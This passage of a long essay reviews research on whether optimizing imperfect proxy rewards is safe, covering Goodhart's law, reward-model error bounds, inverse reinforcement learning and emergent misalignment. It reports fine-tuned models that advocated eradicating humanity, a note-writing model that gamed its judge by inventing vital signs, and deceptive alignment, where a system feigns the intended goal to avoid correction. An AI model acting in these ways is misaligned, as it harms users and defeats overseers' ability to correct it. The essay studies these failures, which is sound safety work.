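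In the second model, a state is a list of n numbers between 0 and 1, such as the positions of atoms in a box. U and V are continuous, and each takes the values 0 and 1 somewhere. V passes the test if the probability that its error on a randomly drawn state exceeds a tolerance α is less than β. Cross and colleagues prove that for every U, and however small α and β are, some catastrophic proxy passes.

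Their construction also adds a spike at the worst state, but the cap on scores requires some extra steps. With U(x) = x, a tolerance of 0.01 and a β of 0.001, it could work as follows:

1. Raise every score below 0.005 to 0.005, and lower every score above 0.995 to 0.995. These changes are within the tolerance, and the best outcome now scores less than 1.
2. Add a spike of width 0.0003 that rises to 1 at x = 0. The worst outcome is now the only maximizer.
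3. Add a spike that falls to 0 at some other point, such as x = 0.5, and extends 0.0003 to either side. V now uses the full range from 0 to 1, as the model requires.

The two spikes cover 0.0009 of the range, so a test case drawn uniformly at random has less than a 0.001 chance of revealing an error above the tolerance. The proof assumes that each individual state has zero chance of being drawn. A tester who knew the worst state could check it directly, but the proxy might have a spike right beside it, where U is almost as low.

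As with tradeoff proxies, the theorems prove only that catastrophic proxies exist. Cross and colleagues describe their construction as "not particularly natural" and expect the most natural proxies that pass a strict test to be well aligned.

### When a low average error is enough

For learned reward functions, the link between average error and loss depends on how often the test data include the outcomes the agent will choose. *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (Huang, Block and colleagues, 2025) analyses this for a language model whose responses are selected by an imperfect reward function. It measures the reward function's average squared error on the responses the model ordinarily gives.

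Suppose a reward function's root-mean-square error over a model's responses is 0.01, on a scale from 0 to 1. If the model gives a certain response once in 10,000 times, the reward function could be wrong about that response by 1 and exactly right about all the others. Its average error would be 1 for a policy that always gave that response.

The *coverage coefficient* C measures how far a policy departs from ordinary behaviour. It is the average, over the policy's own responses, of the policy's probability of giving a response divided by the original model's probability of giving it. C is 1 for the original model and 10,000 for the policy that always gives the rare response. A policy's average error is at most s√C, where s is the root-mean-square error. Here that bound is 0.01 × 100 = 1.

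Putting this into the two-point bound shows that a low average error ensures a low loss when the coverage coefficients are small. The policy that maximizes the proxy loses at most s times the sum of the square roots of its own coverage coefficient and the best policy's. With s = 0.01 and both coefficients equal to 4, the loss is at most 0.04. If both are 10,000, the bound is 2, which is useless on a scale from 0 to 1. *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation* (2026) similarly describes a coverage coefficient as an amplification factor for reward errors.

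Using the reward function more cleverly cannot remove this dependence. Huang and colleagues prove that for any selection method, there are cases in which some policy with a coefficient of at most C beats it by at least s√C/4. With s = 0.01 and C = 10,000, the gap is at least 0.25.

*How to post-train on a surrogate* (Dandapanthula, Sadhuka and colleagues, 2026) demonstrates this problem using an AI judge. One language model writes clinical notes from transcripts of doctor-patient conversations, and another scores them for completeness. The judge gives credit for recorded vital signs, so it overrates notes that invent them. Only 1.6 percent of the first model's original notes contained three or more invented vital signs.

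The researchers revised the judge's scoring instructions using eight notes with reference ratings, which came from a stronger language model instead of doctors. They then trained the writer to score well. When the eight were ordinary notes, the share of the writer's notes with three or more invented vital signs rose to 19.8 percent, and the average quality rating fell from 0.651 to 0.563. When the eight instead came from a distribution designed to cover what optimization might favour, the share fell to 1.0 percent and the average quality rating rose slightly, to 0.658.

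In a second experiment, they deliberately introduced the error by telling the judge to reward agreement with a user's wrong answers to trivia questions. The original model answered 3.1 percent of the questions wrongly, and optimizing for the judge raised this to 37.7 percent. Correcting the judge with 256 labels on ordinary answers left the error rate above 33 percent, because 97 percent of those answers were right. With 256 labels from the special distribution, half of them on wrong answers, the rate fell to 2.1 percent.

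So a tester can find rare errors with much less effort by looking where an optimizer might go, but this requires some idea of where that is. Dandapanthula and colleagues derive their distribution by assuming that both the true reward and the corrected judge lie within a certain distance of the original judge. They acknowledge that this assumption typically cannot be verified.

### Distances that bound the loss

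Another way to repair the continuity argument is to replace average error with a measure of closeness that does limit the loss. *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (Gleave, Dennis and colleagues, 2020) proposes one called EPIC (Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison). Like the distance that Skalse and colleagues use, EPIC first removes differences that never affect which policy is best. It then computes the correlation ρ between the two reward functions over a chosen distribution of *transitions* (a situation, an action and the situation that follows). The distance is √((1 − ρ)/2), which is 0 for perfectly correlated rewards and 1 for exactly opposite ones.

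Gleave and colleagues prove that the loss is at most proportional to this distance multiplied by a factor K. K must be at least as large as the highest ratio between a transition's probability under the optimal policy for either reward function and its probability under the chosen distribution. K therefore plays the same role as the coverage coefficient, but depends on the worst ratio rather than an average.

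In the spike example, the correlation between U and V is about 0.998, and the corresponding distance is only 0.03. But if the range consists of a million equally weighted outcomes, an agent that always picks one of them makes it a million times more likely, and the bound then allows a loss far larger than the whole range. In a finite world, an even distribution over all transitions always covers every transition, but K can be as large as the number of actions times the square of the number of situations. With 1,000 situations and 10 actions, K can reach 10 million.

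Skalse and colleagues object that EPIC compares the loss with the overall size of the reward function, not with the range of total rewards the agent can achieve. A loss could therefore look small even if it covered that whole range. Their own measures, STARC (Standardised Reward Comparison), correct this by bounding the loss as a share of the achievable range.

Skalse and colleagues also support the choice of STARC measures by proving that any two distances that limit the worst-case loss from both above and below agree up to constant factors. In their geometric picture, each policy is a point in a many-sided solid, a reward function is a direction, and the best policy lies furthest in that direction. The worst-case loss then depends on the angle between the directions of the two reward functions, measured within the solid. In their tests on 49,152 pairs of reward functions in randomly generated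 worlds with 32 states, a STARC distance had a correlation of 0.856 with the loss, compared with 0.778 for EPIC.

The constant factors depend on the environment and can be large, so whether a small distance is reassuring depends on the size of the environment. For a single choice among finitely many outcomes, a simple distance of the same kind subtracts each function's average, rescales the result to length 1 and measures the gap between the two rescaled functions, which is at most 2. Suppose the outcomes' true values are evenly spaced from 0 to 1, and the proxy is wrong only about the worst outcome, which it values at 1.01. The distance is about 0.11 with 1,000 outcomes and about 0.0035 with a million. In both cases the agent picks the worst outcome and loses the entire range, so the constant that turns distance into loss must be at least 9 with 1,000 outcomes and at least about 286 with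 a million.

The distance is also hard to measure because it requires the true reward, which Gleave and colleagues acknowledge is rarely available outside benchmarks. *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (2022) adds that EPIC evaluates learned rewards on transitions outside their training data, where their values are inaccurate. Leaving out impossible transitions solves part of this problem, but leaving out rare ones that an optimizer can reach would hide the errors that matter. Estimates can also be noisy. In a simulated reaching task, Skalse and colleagues estimated a distance of 0.90 between two rewards that rank all policies identically, when the correct distance was 0. They estimated 1.71 for two opposite rewards, so their estimates were inaccurate but in the right order.

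Changing what counts as a loss can also make the optimistic result easier to prove. *Best-of-N* sampling draws N responses from a language model and returns the one with the highest proxy score. *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* (2026) proves that this method is optimal if the proxy is accurate about which of two responses wins a comparison. But it also measures the result by win rate, where a slightly worse response and a disastrous one count the same.

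### Smooth and simple functions

An optimist could reply that spikes are artificial and that learned functions are usually smooth. A *Lipschitz condition* makes smoothness precise by limiting how fast a function can change. If a function has a Lipschitz constant of L, its values at two outcomes differ by at most L times the distance between them. In the spike example, the constant is 1 for U and 1,009 for V.

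If the constants of U and V were both at most 1, the error V − U would have a constant of at most 2. The error could then be large at one outcome only if it were also fairly large over a wide range around it, which would raise the average. With an average error of 0.0005, the uniform error would be at most about 0.045 and the loss at most 0.09. Testing would also become reliable, because ten evenly spaced tests can put every outcome within 0.05 of a tested one. The error anywhere would then be at most 0.1 above the largest error in the tests.

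This guarantee weakens quickly as outcomes have more dimensions. Suppose n numbers between 0 and 1 describe each outcome, and the error can change by at most twice the largest change in any of them. Testing ten values of each number in every combination takes 10ⁿ tests. The average error also becomes less informative, because a large error in one corner takes up a smaller share of the space as n grows.

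| Dimensions (n) | Tests needed to limit the untested error to 0.1 | Lowest average error if the error is 1 somewhere |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 0.25 |
| 3 | 1,000 | 0.03 |
| 10 | 10 billion | 0.00009 |
| 20 | 10²⁰ | 0.00000005 |

The last column gives the average error, 1/(2ⁿ(n + 1)), when the error falls steadily from 1 in a corner to 0 halfway along each side. Such an error is gradual and wide in each dimension, but in ten dimensions it covers less than a thousandth of the space. An agent that pushes every quantity to its limit will end up in a corner.

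Berner, Grohs and Voigtlaender (2022) prove a related result for neural networks in *Learning ReLU networks to high uniform accuracy is intractable*. To recover every function that a network of a given size can represent, any learning method needs a number of samples that grows exponentially with the number of inputs if the maximum error must be low. If only the average error must be low, polynomial growth is enough. With 15 inputs, seven layers and parameters no larger than 2, guaranteeing a maximum error of 1/1024 would take more samples than the estimated number of atoms in the universe. This holds even if the method chooses each sample based on earlier ones.

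The result concerns the hardest functions in the class, and knowing more about the function can make the task manageable. But the gap between average and maximum error also appears in small experiments. Berner and colleagues trained a network on 1,000 samples of a function of one variable. The network's average error was 0.0028, and its maximum error was 0.19, almost 70 times as large.

A smooth proxy is not enough if the true utility changes abruptly, as it does in the expedition example. In another experiment by Berner and colleagues, the largest errors came from spikes in the target function that fell between the training samples.

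Developers could also train directly for a low maximum error. *Sup-Norm Convergence of Deep Neural Network Estimator for Nonparametric Regression* (Imaizumi, 2023) finds that ordinary adversarial training, which penalizes errors on deliberately altered inputs, may not converge to the correct function no matter how much data is used. A corrected version does converge, and its maximum error shrinks at the best possible rate as the amount of data grows.

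A learned function can perform well on average without being smooth. *Mind the spikes* (2023) studies functions that fit noisy data exactly, including its mistakes, and still predict well on average. These functions combine a smooth part with narrow spikes at the data points. If a rater mistakenly gave a terrible outcome the top score, such a function would give it the top score too, and could still be accurate almost everywhere else.

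Cross and colleagues consider a version of the reply based on simplicity. Learning methods seem to favour simple functions, and adding a spike makes a function more complicated. But how simple a function is depends on the language used to describe it, and choosing a suitable language can make any particular function as probable or improbable as one likes. To estimate the chance of a catastrophic proxy, one would therefore need to know which language matches a given training process.

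A simple function can also have errors that are rare in the test data. "The more vital signs a note records, the better" is a simple rule, and it gives similar notes similar scores. It fails on notes with invented vital signs, but an ordinary sample of eight notes will probably not include any of these.

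## The errors that training leaves in learned objectives

Grace expects a system trained on many examples to end up close to human values, and she treats omissions as a mistake people make when writing values down from memory. But a trained system can also leave out a value, even if it gets every training example right.

Suppose a city trains a system to judge how well schools spend their money. The correct score for a school that spends x on teaching and y on meals is log x + log y, but each school in the training data spends equally on both. The formula 2 log x therefore gives every school exactly the right score, and it would pass a test on any number of new schools with equal spending. If the system later has to divide a budget itself, maximizing the correct score would mean splitting the money equally, while maximizing 2 log x would mean spending all of it on teaching and none on meals.

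The formula a log x + (2 − a) log y fits these data perfectly for any value of a. It is correct if a is 1, omits meals if a is 2, and treats meals as harmful if a is 3. Which one the system learns depends on its *inductive bias*, its tendency to learn some rules over others that fit equally well. Minimizing the sum of the squared weights gives a = 1, while favoring formulas with few terms gives 2 log x or 2 log y.

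In his talk *How likely is deceptive alignment?*, the alignment researcher Evan Hubinger describes a real case in which a model could sort its training examples equally well by colour or by shape. Training consistently produced a model that used colour.

Grace could reply that richer data break such ties. A learner might accept any formula that is within 0.01 of the true value for every school in the data. The formula's error for a school is (a − 1) log(x/y), so if no school's two budgets differ by more than 1 percent, the learner could leave out meals and still meet that standard. Adding one school that spends twice as much on teaching as on meals would force a to be within about 0.015 of 1, and an agent that optimizes the formula would then waste only about a hundredth of a percent of its budget. Adding a million schools that spend equally on both would not narrow the range of a at all,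 so variety in the schools' spending matters more here than the number of schools.

Some objectives are harder to tell apart. Yudkowsky describes a universe of discoveries that nobody is there to enjoy, where the missing value is conscious experience. As far as anyone knows, every person who has ever acted delighted was conscious, so human behaviour offers no example of delighted behaviour without consciousness. But people have imagined such cases and written what they think of them, so a learner that draws on their writing has evidence that a learner restricted to their behaviour lacks.

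### Learning values from imperfect behaviour

No data set contains the true utility of an outcome, so a learner has to infer it from people's choices or ratings, which are sometimes mistaken. *Inverse reinforcement learning* infers a reward function from behaviour, using a model of how behaviour depends on reward. The usual model is that people are noisily rational, meaning they choose better actions more often than worse ones.

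*Human irrationality* (2021) gives an example in which this model misleads the learner. A person on a grid walks to a reward at the bottom and ignores another at the top. A learner that assumes noisy rationality concludes that the top reward cannot be much larger. But if the person plans no more than four steps ahead, they do not see the top reward, and that reward could be far larger. More demonstrations from the same person would not correct the error. Grace's claim that more data shrinks the distance between an AI's values and human values therefore depends on the learner having roughly the right model of people.

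In *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) asked whether a learner with a roughly correct model of people will infer their preferences roughly correctly. In one example, an action is a number between 0 and 1. People with a parameter θ near 1 prefer high numbers, and people with θ near 0 prefer low ones. The learner observes the action 0.9 and infers that θ is close to 1. But suppose people with θ below 0.001 are a billion times as likely as the model predicts to choose an action within some tiny distance of 0.9. If that distance is small enough, they still hardly ever do so, and the model describes their overall behaviour almost perfectly. Yet if the learner is watching one of them, its estimate of θ is almost as wrong as it could be.

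Hong and colleagues prove that when actions vary continuously, such a quirk can be constructed for any data set and any model of people, however closely the model must match the person's real behaviour. They consider this unlikely in practice because the quirk must lie exactly on the observed actions, much as the spike in a catastrophic proxy must lie on the worst outcome.

They also prove a reassuring bound on the expected squared error in the inferred parameters, which is at most a constant times the average KL divergence between the person's behaviour and the model. The bound requires that the data single out one best-fitting reward function and that the person's choice probabilities be *strongly log-concave* in the reward parameters. Log-concavity roughly means that once increasing a parameter makes an action less likely, increasing it further cannot make the action more likely again.

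This bound can still be very loose. For a person who misjudges the consequences of actions, Hong and colleagues bound the divergence by the size of the misjudgement times 2AR/(1 − γ)², where A is the number of actions, R is the largest reward and γ is the discount factor. With four actions, rewards of at most 1 and γ = 0.99, the multiplier is 80,000.

The errors in their experiments were much milder. They simulated people moving on a grid who were short-sighted or underestimated the risk of slipping, and they recruited ten people to steer a simulated lunar lander. These players tended to misjudge gravity and crash before they reached the landing pad. As the learner's model came closer to how they played, its estimate of the pad's location improved, with no sign that a small error in the model could cause a very large error in the estimate. But the learner already knew the form of the reward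 function and had to estimate only one number, so in these experiments it could not leave out part of the reward function.

Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, drop both assumptions and reach a more pessimistic conclusion. They measure error with a STARC distance, scaled here to run from 0 to 1. If the learner is wrong about the person's discount factor by any amount, the distance between the learned reward function and the person's true one is not guaranteed to be below 0.5, which corresponds to an angle of 60 degrees between them. The same is true if the learner is slightly wrong about how actions change the world.

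The trouble comes from rewards that do not affect the agent's choices, such as a bonus that it gets for entering a room and loses on leaving. The bonus can be any size, but it cancels out only if it is adjusted for the correct discount factor. If the adjustment assumes a factor of 0.99 and the true factor is 0.98, a hundredth of the bonus remains as a real reward for being in the room. A bonus of 1,000 then leaves a reward of 10, which could outweigh everything the person cares about.

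Not every error in the model matters. Skalse and Abate note that the learner can be completely wrong about how noisily people follow their preferences and still infer the right ranking of policies. For other errors, they suggest that restricting the possible reward functions in advance might restore a guarantee, as long as the restriction doesn't exclude the true reward function.

Both sets of theorems can be right, because the assumptions made by Hong and colleagues exclude many of the cases in which Skalse and Abate find problems. The dispute is over whether those assumptions are realistic. Skalse and Abate object that real data are rarely enough to identify a single reward function, and that nobody has established when strong log-concavity holds. Hong and colleagues acknowledge that it fails even in a simple navigation problem.

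### Small changes to a trained model

Language models provide more direct evidence on whether a small change in training has a small effect. In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues *fine-tuned* several models, meaning they trained finished models a little further, on answers containing code with security flaws. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) recounts that the models then began giving toxic responses to prompts unrelated to code, an effect researchers call *emergent misalignment*. Fine-tuning on secure code, or on insecure code presented as educational, did not have this effect. One model told users to electrocute themselves and advocated eradicating humanity. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) gives the rate of such behaviour as about 20 percent for GPT-4o and 50 percent for GPT-4.1.

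Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, produced emergent misalignment by training models on bad advice in eight fields, including health, law and car maintenance, with 6,000 questions in each. A model trained on bad car advice suggested robbing a bank when asked for quick ways to make money. Models trained on correct answers showed no such change. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) reports misalignment rates of 27 to 35 percent on 168 prompts outside the training subject for models fine-tuned on medical, financial or sports advice.

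These results can be understood as another tie between rules that fit the training examples. A model that sees only bad medical answers could learn to give bad medical advice or to behave badly in general. *Knowingly Wrong* (2026) describes an argument by Soligo and colleagues that models learn the broad rule because it is easier for the training process to find. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) tried different learning schedules but found no strong example of a model that fitted the narrow data at least as well and behaved better elsewhere.

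Wang and colleagues propose a reason why the broad rule is easy to find. They found a pattern in GPT-4o's internal activity that is strongest on quotations from morally dubious characters. Strengthening the pattern made the original model misbehave, and weakening it suppressed misbehaviour in the fine-tuned models. They suggest that the model learned to imitate many characters from its original training text, and that fine-tuning on bad answers strengthens its imitation of the unpleasant ones. The model has therefore already learned most of what the change requires, and a few thousand examples can change its behaviour a great deal.

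The experiments also offer some support for Grace. All the answers in the main data sets were bad, whereas she imagines a developer who trains on good examples and makes small errors. When Wang and colleagues mixed good and bad answers, misalignment appeared only when at least about a quarter of the health advice or three quarters of the code was bad. When 5 percent of the answers were bad, the internal pattern was already stronger, but the models still passed the behavioural tests. The damage also seemed easy to repair. Training on about 120 examples of secure code reduced the misalignment score of a model previously trained on insecure code to 0.1 percent.

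Later work casts some doubt on how complete such repairs are. Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, first found that 40 examples of sound financial advice realigned a model, which then resisted a second round of bad advice. But the sound answers were much longer than the bad ones, and when the researchers matched the lengths, the rapid recovery largely disappeared and a second round of bad advice could misalign the model again. *Knowingly Wrong* also describes experiments in which diluting the bad data, or training on good data afterwards, hid the misalignment from general tests, but the models still misbehaved on prompts that resembled the original training data.

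The size of the effect varies greatly between models. Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, fine-tuned eight models on each of 13 data sets and tested them for eight kinds of bad behaviour outside the training subject. They scored each change from 0, for no increase in bad behaviour, to 1, for the largest increase possible. Average scores ranged from 0.001 for Qwen3.8-27B to 0.565 for Ministral-3-14B and had no clear relationship to model size. Both extremes need some caution, because the fine-tuning method left much of Qwen's unusual architecture unchanged, and Ministral also lost almost seven percentage points on tests of general ability, so some of its bad answers may have been mistakes.

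Domingues and colleagues also compared their results with the eight questions that researchers usually ask. Averaged over the models, fine-tuning on insecure code produced a misalignment rate of zero on those questions, although the discrimination score rose by 0.18. A developer who relied on those questions would have concluded that the fine-tuning had no effect.

So a small amount of training does not guarantee a small change in behaviour. But the effect depends heavily on the content of the data, and nobody has shown that a few accidental errors among mostly good examples would have a similar effect.

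### Knowing human values and acting on them

Models that misbehave after fine-tuning may still know what people consider right. When Wang and colleagues trained reasoning models by rewarding bad answers, some of the models wrote in their reasoning that they were playing a "bad boy" character. A model needs some idea of what counts as bad to play such a character.

There is good evidence that current models can predict human moral judgements. In *Agreement Is Not Alignment*, Machidon, Centa Strahovnik and colleagues (2026) asked people and models to judge 500 short cases, such as whether an excuse for breaking a duty was reasonable. Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and ChatGPT 5.2 matched the majority human answer in 88 to 89 percent of cases, while pairs of people agreed in 88 percent. The comparison slightly favours the models, since a majority answer is usually easier to match than one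 person's, but their predictions are clearly close to human judgements.

The models' reasons were less similar to people's. When people and models judged an everyday action wrong, they chose their reasons from a list of ten principles, such as harm, honesty and respect. The average overlap was 0.35 between a person and a model, 0.42 between two people and 0.69 between two of the three leading models. The gap between people and models is modest, since people often disagreed with each other about the reasons too. The gap still matters because two judges who agree for different reasons may disagree about a new case, just as log x + log y and 2 log x are equal when x = y but differ otherwise. Machidon and colleagues caution that the reasons a model states may not be what produced its answer.

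Other studies find errors that high agreement with human judgments can hide. In *Value Entanglement* (2026), three models' moral ratings of sentences correlated with human ratings at 0.91 to 0.98. But several open models, unlike people, tended to rate sentences with more grammatical errors as morally worse. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes experiments with the Moral Machine, a set of dilemmas about whom a self-driving car should save. Larger models usually shared the majority's preference, but they chose that side almost every time, even where people were divided. An agent that turned a mild human preference into a fixed rule would favour the right side but give that preference far too much weight.

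A system that predicts human judgements perfectly might not act on them. A con artist may understand what a victim values better than the victim's friends do. Similarly, a system could contain an accurate estimate of the true utility U while a different function, V, determines what it does. Grace's argument works only if V is close to U, so evidence that a model can predict U is not enough. *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (2026) notes that people have rated models' moral advice as highly as that of professional ethicists, but that models' judgements about concrete cases often depart from the principles they endorse.

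If a system already represents human values accurately, training only has to connect that representation to its choices, which may take fewer examples than teaching it the values from nothing. In *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be*, Carlsmith adds that the connection need not resemble a human conscience. He finds it plausible that if a mix of strange drives produces the fairly good behaviour of current systems in unfamiliar situations, a similar mix could do the same in more powerful ones. That would help a developer who needs reliable behaviour, but it would not show that the error is bounded across everything a strong optimizer could reach.

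### Systems that only appear to share the goal

Hubinger accepts that the continuity argument mostly works for a system whose goal roughly approximates the intended one. As long as the system acts on its goal during training, its mistakes are visible and further training can reduce them. He thinks the argument fails for *deceptive alignment*, which Grace sets aside. In this case, a system pretends to have the intended goal so that its developers will not change its real one. Because it behaves well whatever its real goal is, training no longer pushes that goal towards the intended one.

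This is also a tie, but more varied data may not break it. One unusual school was enough to separate log x + log y from 2 log x because the two formulas gave it different scores. But a deceptive system would also score that school correctly. The two kinds of system would behave differently only if the deceptive one believed it could act freely, and developers might find it hard to create that belief safely. Hubinger also points out that deception could begin after training, if a system with a slightly wrong goal realizes that pretending would serve it.

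Grace herself calls the distance between such a system's values and human values "probably unacceptably large". Researchers disagree sharply about how likely training is to produce one. Hubinger treats this as a question about inductive bias, like the choice between colour and shape, and asks which system training will find if an honest one and a deceptive one would do equally well. Wheaton, in *Deceptive Alignment is <1% Likely by Default*, argues that deception is very unlikely to arise in transformative AI, meaning AI powerful enough to change society profoundly, unless something specifically encourages it. The order in which a system learns things could matter, because a system that acquires the intended goal before it understands its own training has no other goal to protect by pretending. If it acquires some other lasting goal first, understanding its training better gives it a reason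 to pretend.

Developers can also look for deception directly. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, Hubinger wrote that people could still understand what the models of the time were doing by reviewing the models' work. He expects this to become harder as systems become more capable than their reviewers.

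## Stronger optimization and wider options

A proxy with errors like these may do no harm while the system optimizing it is weak. Greater capability can change this by widening the reachable set and by letting the system search it more thoroughly.

Widening the reachable set can raise the uniform error but never lower it, because the old errors remain. A previously harmless mistake can then cause harm, as it did when a table became free at Saffron House or when the cap on options rose. Some new options will be good, so a wider set can also raise the true utility of the agent's choice.

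Searching harder leaves the uniform error unchanged but makes the agent more likely to find an outcome where the error is large. Suppose the proxy V equals the true utility U for 999 of every thousand outcomes, whose utilities are evenly spread from 0 to 1. The remaining outcome in each thousand has a true utility of 0 but a proxy score of 2. An agent draws n outcomes at random and picks the one with the highest proxy score. If it draws any of the overrated outcomes, it picks one and gets 0, so its expected true utility is 0.999ⁿ × n/(n + 1).

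| Outcomes drawn (n) | Expected true utility | Expected proxy score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 10 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| 31 | 0.94 | 1.00 |
| 100 | 0.90 | 1.09 |
| 1,000 | 0.37 | 1.63 |
| 10,000 | 0.00005 | 2.00 |

True utility peaks at about 31 draws and then falls, while the proxy score keeps rising, so someone watching only the score would not notice the decline.

### Goodhart's law

The economist Charles Goodhart wrote in 1975 that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once people rely on it for control. Goodhart's law is now better known in the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern's wording: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant distinguished four mechanisms behind the law in 2018, and *Embedded Agency* (2019) describes them.

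*Regressional Goodhart* occurs whenever the proxy is imperfectly correlated with the goal. A coach who picks basketball players by height alone will get a fairly good team, but the players will be less exceptional at basketball than in height. *Extremal Goodhart* occurs when optimization pushes outcomes beyond the range in which the correlation holds. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) give the example of a reward model trained on answers among which the longer ones are always better, which may keep rewarding length after extra length stops improving an answer. The other two mechanisms are causal, where raising the proxy does nothing for the goal because a third factor causes both, and adversarial, where another agent manipulates the proxy.

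Regressional Goodhart is the easiest to correct for, since a coach can expect less of the tallest players. Extremal Goodhart is harder to anticipate, because the proxy's behaviour in ordinary cases is little help in predicting a sharp change elsewhere.

### Whether the goal or the error has the heavier tail

Suppose a proxy is V = U + ξ, where U is the true utility and ξ is the error, and an agent picks at random from the outcomes that score above some threshold. A very high score could come from a high true utility or from a large error. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, prove that the result of selecting for high scores depends on the tails of the distributions of U and ξ, meaning how quickly extreme values become rare. In a *light-tailed* distribution, they become rare at least exponentially fast, as with people's heights. In a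 *heavy-tailed* distribution, they become rare more slowly, as with people's wealth.

If U and the error ξ are independent and follow normal distributions with the same spread, a score of 10 most probably combines a U of about 5 with an error of about 5, because two fairly rare values are much more likely than one extremely rare value. On average, each extra point of score brings half a point of real improvement. If the error is heavy-tailed and U is not, a high enough score most probably combines an ordinary U with an enormous error.

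Suppose U is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, and the error ξ is independent of U and averages 0.015. If ξ has an exponential distribution, which is light-tailed, the probability that ξ exceeds x falls to an eighth each time x increases by 0.031. If ξ has a power-law distribution, where that probability is (0.01/x)³ for x above 0.01, it falls to an eighth each time x doubles. In both cases, the correlation between V and U across all outcomes is above 0.998.

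| Outcomes selected | Average true utility, exponential error | Average true utility, power-law error |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| Top half | 0.750 | 0.750 |
| Top 1 in 100 | 0.985 | 0.991 |
| Top 1 in 10,000 | 0.985 | 0.938 |
| Top 1 in a million | 0.985 | 0.717 |
| Top 1 in 100 million | 0.985 | 0.553 |

In the power-law case, an outcome with true utility u scores above a high threshold m with probability (0.01/(m − u))³. When m is very large, this probability is nearly the same for every u between 0 and 1, so a high score carries almost no information about true utility. Once m exceeds 1.01, the average true utility of the selected outcomes is m/(2m − 1), which falls back towards 0.5, the average for outcomes chosen at random, as m grows.

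El-Mhamdi and Hoang call the law *weak* when further optimization becomes useless, as in the exponential column, and *strong* when it becomes harmful, as in the power-law column. If the true utility has a heavier tail than the error, high scores remain a good guide. For heavy-tailed errors, they suggest that selecting less than a fraction √(1/ρ² − 1) of outcomes may be counterproductive, where ρ is the correlation between V and U. This threshold is about the top half of outcomes for a correlation of 0.9 and the top 14 percent for 0.99.

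These results assume that the error is independent of U, and dependence can make the outcome much worse. El-Mhamdi and Hoang construct a case in which the error averages zero and has the same variance at every level of U, but has the heaviest tail where U is lowest. As selection gets stricter, expected true utility falls without limit. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, study a case where low values of U tend to come with large errors. Expected true utility again falls, this time to its minimum of zero, and it falls faster when the error's tail is lighter, so a lighter tail is not always safer. But they find that expected true utility keeps rising, even when U and the error are correlated, if the two are jointly normal and U varies more than the error.

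Dependence seems likely when an algorithm changes the people it serves. El-Mhamdi and Hoang simulated a recommender system whose users come to want more of whatever it has shown them. The designer's measure used the right formula for user satisfaction, but one number in it, the strength of this habit, was wrong by a factor of ten. Across 100,000 randomly drawn algorithms, the measure had a correlation of 0.8 with the true goal. The algorithm with the highest measured score had a true score of 986, while the best available true score was 56,539.

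*Take Goodhart Seriously* (Maier, Maier and David, 2025) argues that the strong form is a plausible default for general-purpose AI. Nobody can write down U, so nobody can measure the error's tail or locate in advance the point where optimization turns harmful. The error can also grow in any direction that the proxy leaves unconstrained. This is a reason for caution, but not knowing which tail is heavier does not show that the error's tail is. The limiting results also require errors of unlimited size. If no error in the reachable set exceeds ε, the loss is still at most 2ε however hard the agent searches.

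### When a penalty for moving away does not help

Developers rely on the KL penalty in RLHF to limit the harm from errors in the reward function. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove that this can fail when the reward error is heavy-tailed. Suppose a response from the original model has an error above t with probability 1/t³. Then only one response in a billion has an error above 1,000, and these errors average 1,500. A policy that gives such responses 1 percent of the time, and otherwise behaves as before, raises its average proxy reward by about 15. Its KL divergence from the original is about 0.15.

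The policy can get the same reward with less divergence by using rarer responses with larger errors. If it uses errors above a million, it needs them only once in 100,000 responses, and the divergence drops to about 0.0003. Even larger, rarer errors can bring the divergence arbitrarily close to zero. If true utility is light-tailed, such a policy is hardly better or worse than the original model, despite its high reward. Kwa and his co-authors call this result "catastrophic Goodhart", although it means only that optimization achieves almost nothing. They prove that such policies exist, but whether training finds them depends on the training process.

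They also prove that if U and the error are independent and light-tailed, and U has no upper limit, weakening the penalty raises expected true utility without limit. Without independence, this can fail even if the error is light-tailed and averages zero at every level of U. Suppose U has a standard normal distribution, and the proxy is exactly right except when U lies between −1 and 1, where the error is normal with a standard deviation of 2. An accurate score of 10 requires a U ten standard deviations above average. An outcome with a U of 1 can get the same score with an error of only four and a half standard deviations, which is far more likely. Nearly all the outcomes with very high scores therefore have a true utility of at most 1.

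Kwa and colleagues tested two open reward models and found rewards consistent with light tails. They also searched for unusual text that one of the models would overrate. If 1 percent of responses had been the best example they found, the average reward would have risen by less than 0.03, at a KL divergence of more than 13. They could not search all possible text, so larger errors may exist. But if errors in reward models are usually light-tailed, the harm researchers have seen from optimizing such models more likely comes from some dependence between error and true utility.

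### How much information a safe objective needs

The tail theorems take the distribution of outcomes as given. In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) instead ask how much a designer must convey about true utility before an agent can safely optimize. In their model, the designer fixes a proxy that depends only on outcomes. The agent then learns exactly how its environment works and picks the policy that maximizes the proxy.

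Marklund and his co-authors compare this agent with two others. One acts with no information about the environment or the goal, like an untrained robot that falls over and lies there, which is useless but harmless. The other understands the environment perfectly but maximizes an objective unrelated to the true one, so it rearranges the world, probably with disastrous results. They call performance catastrophic if it falls below a threshold T, which is set between the performance levels of these two agents.

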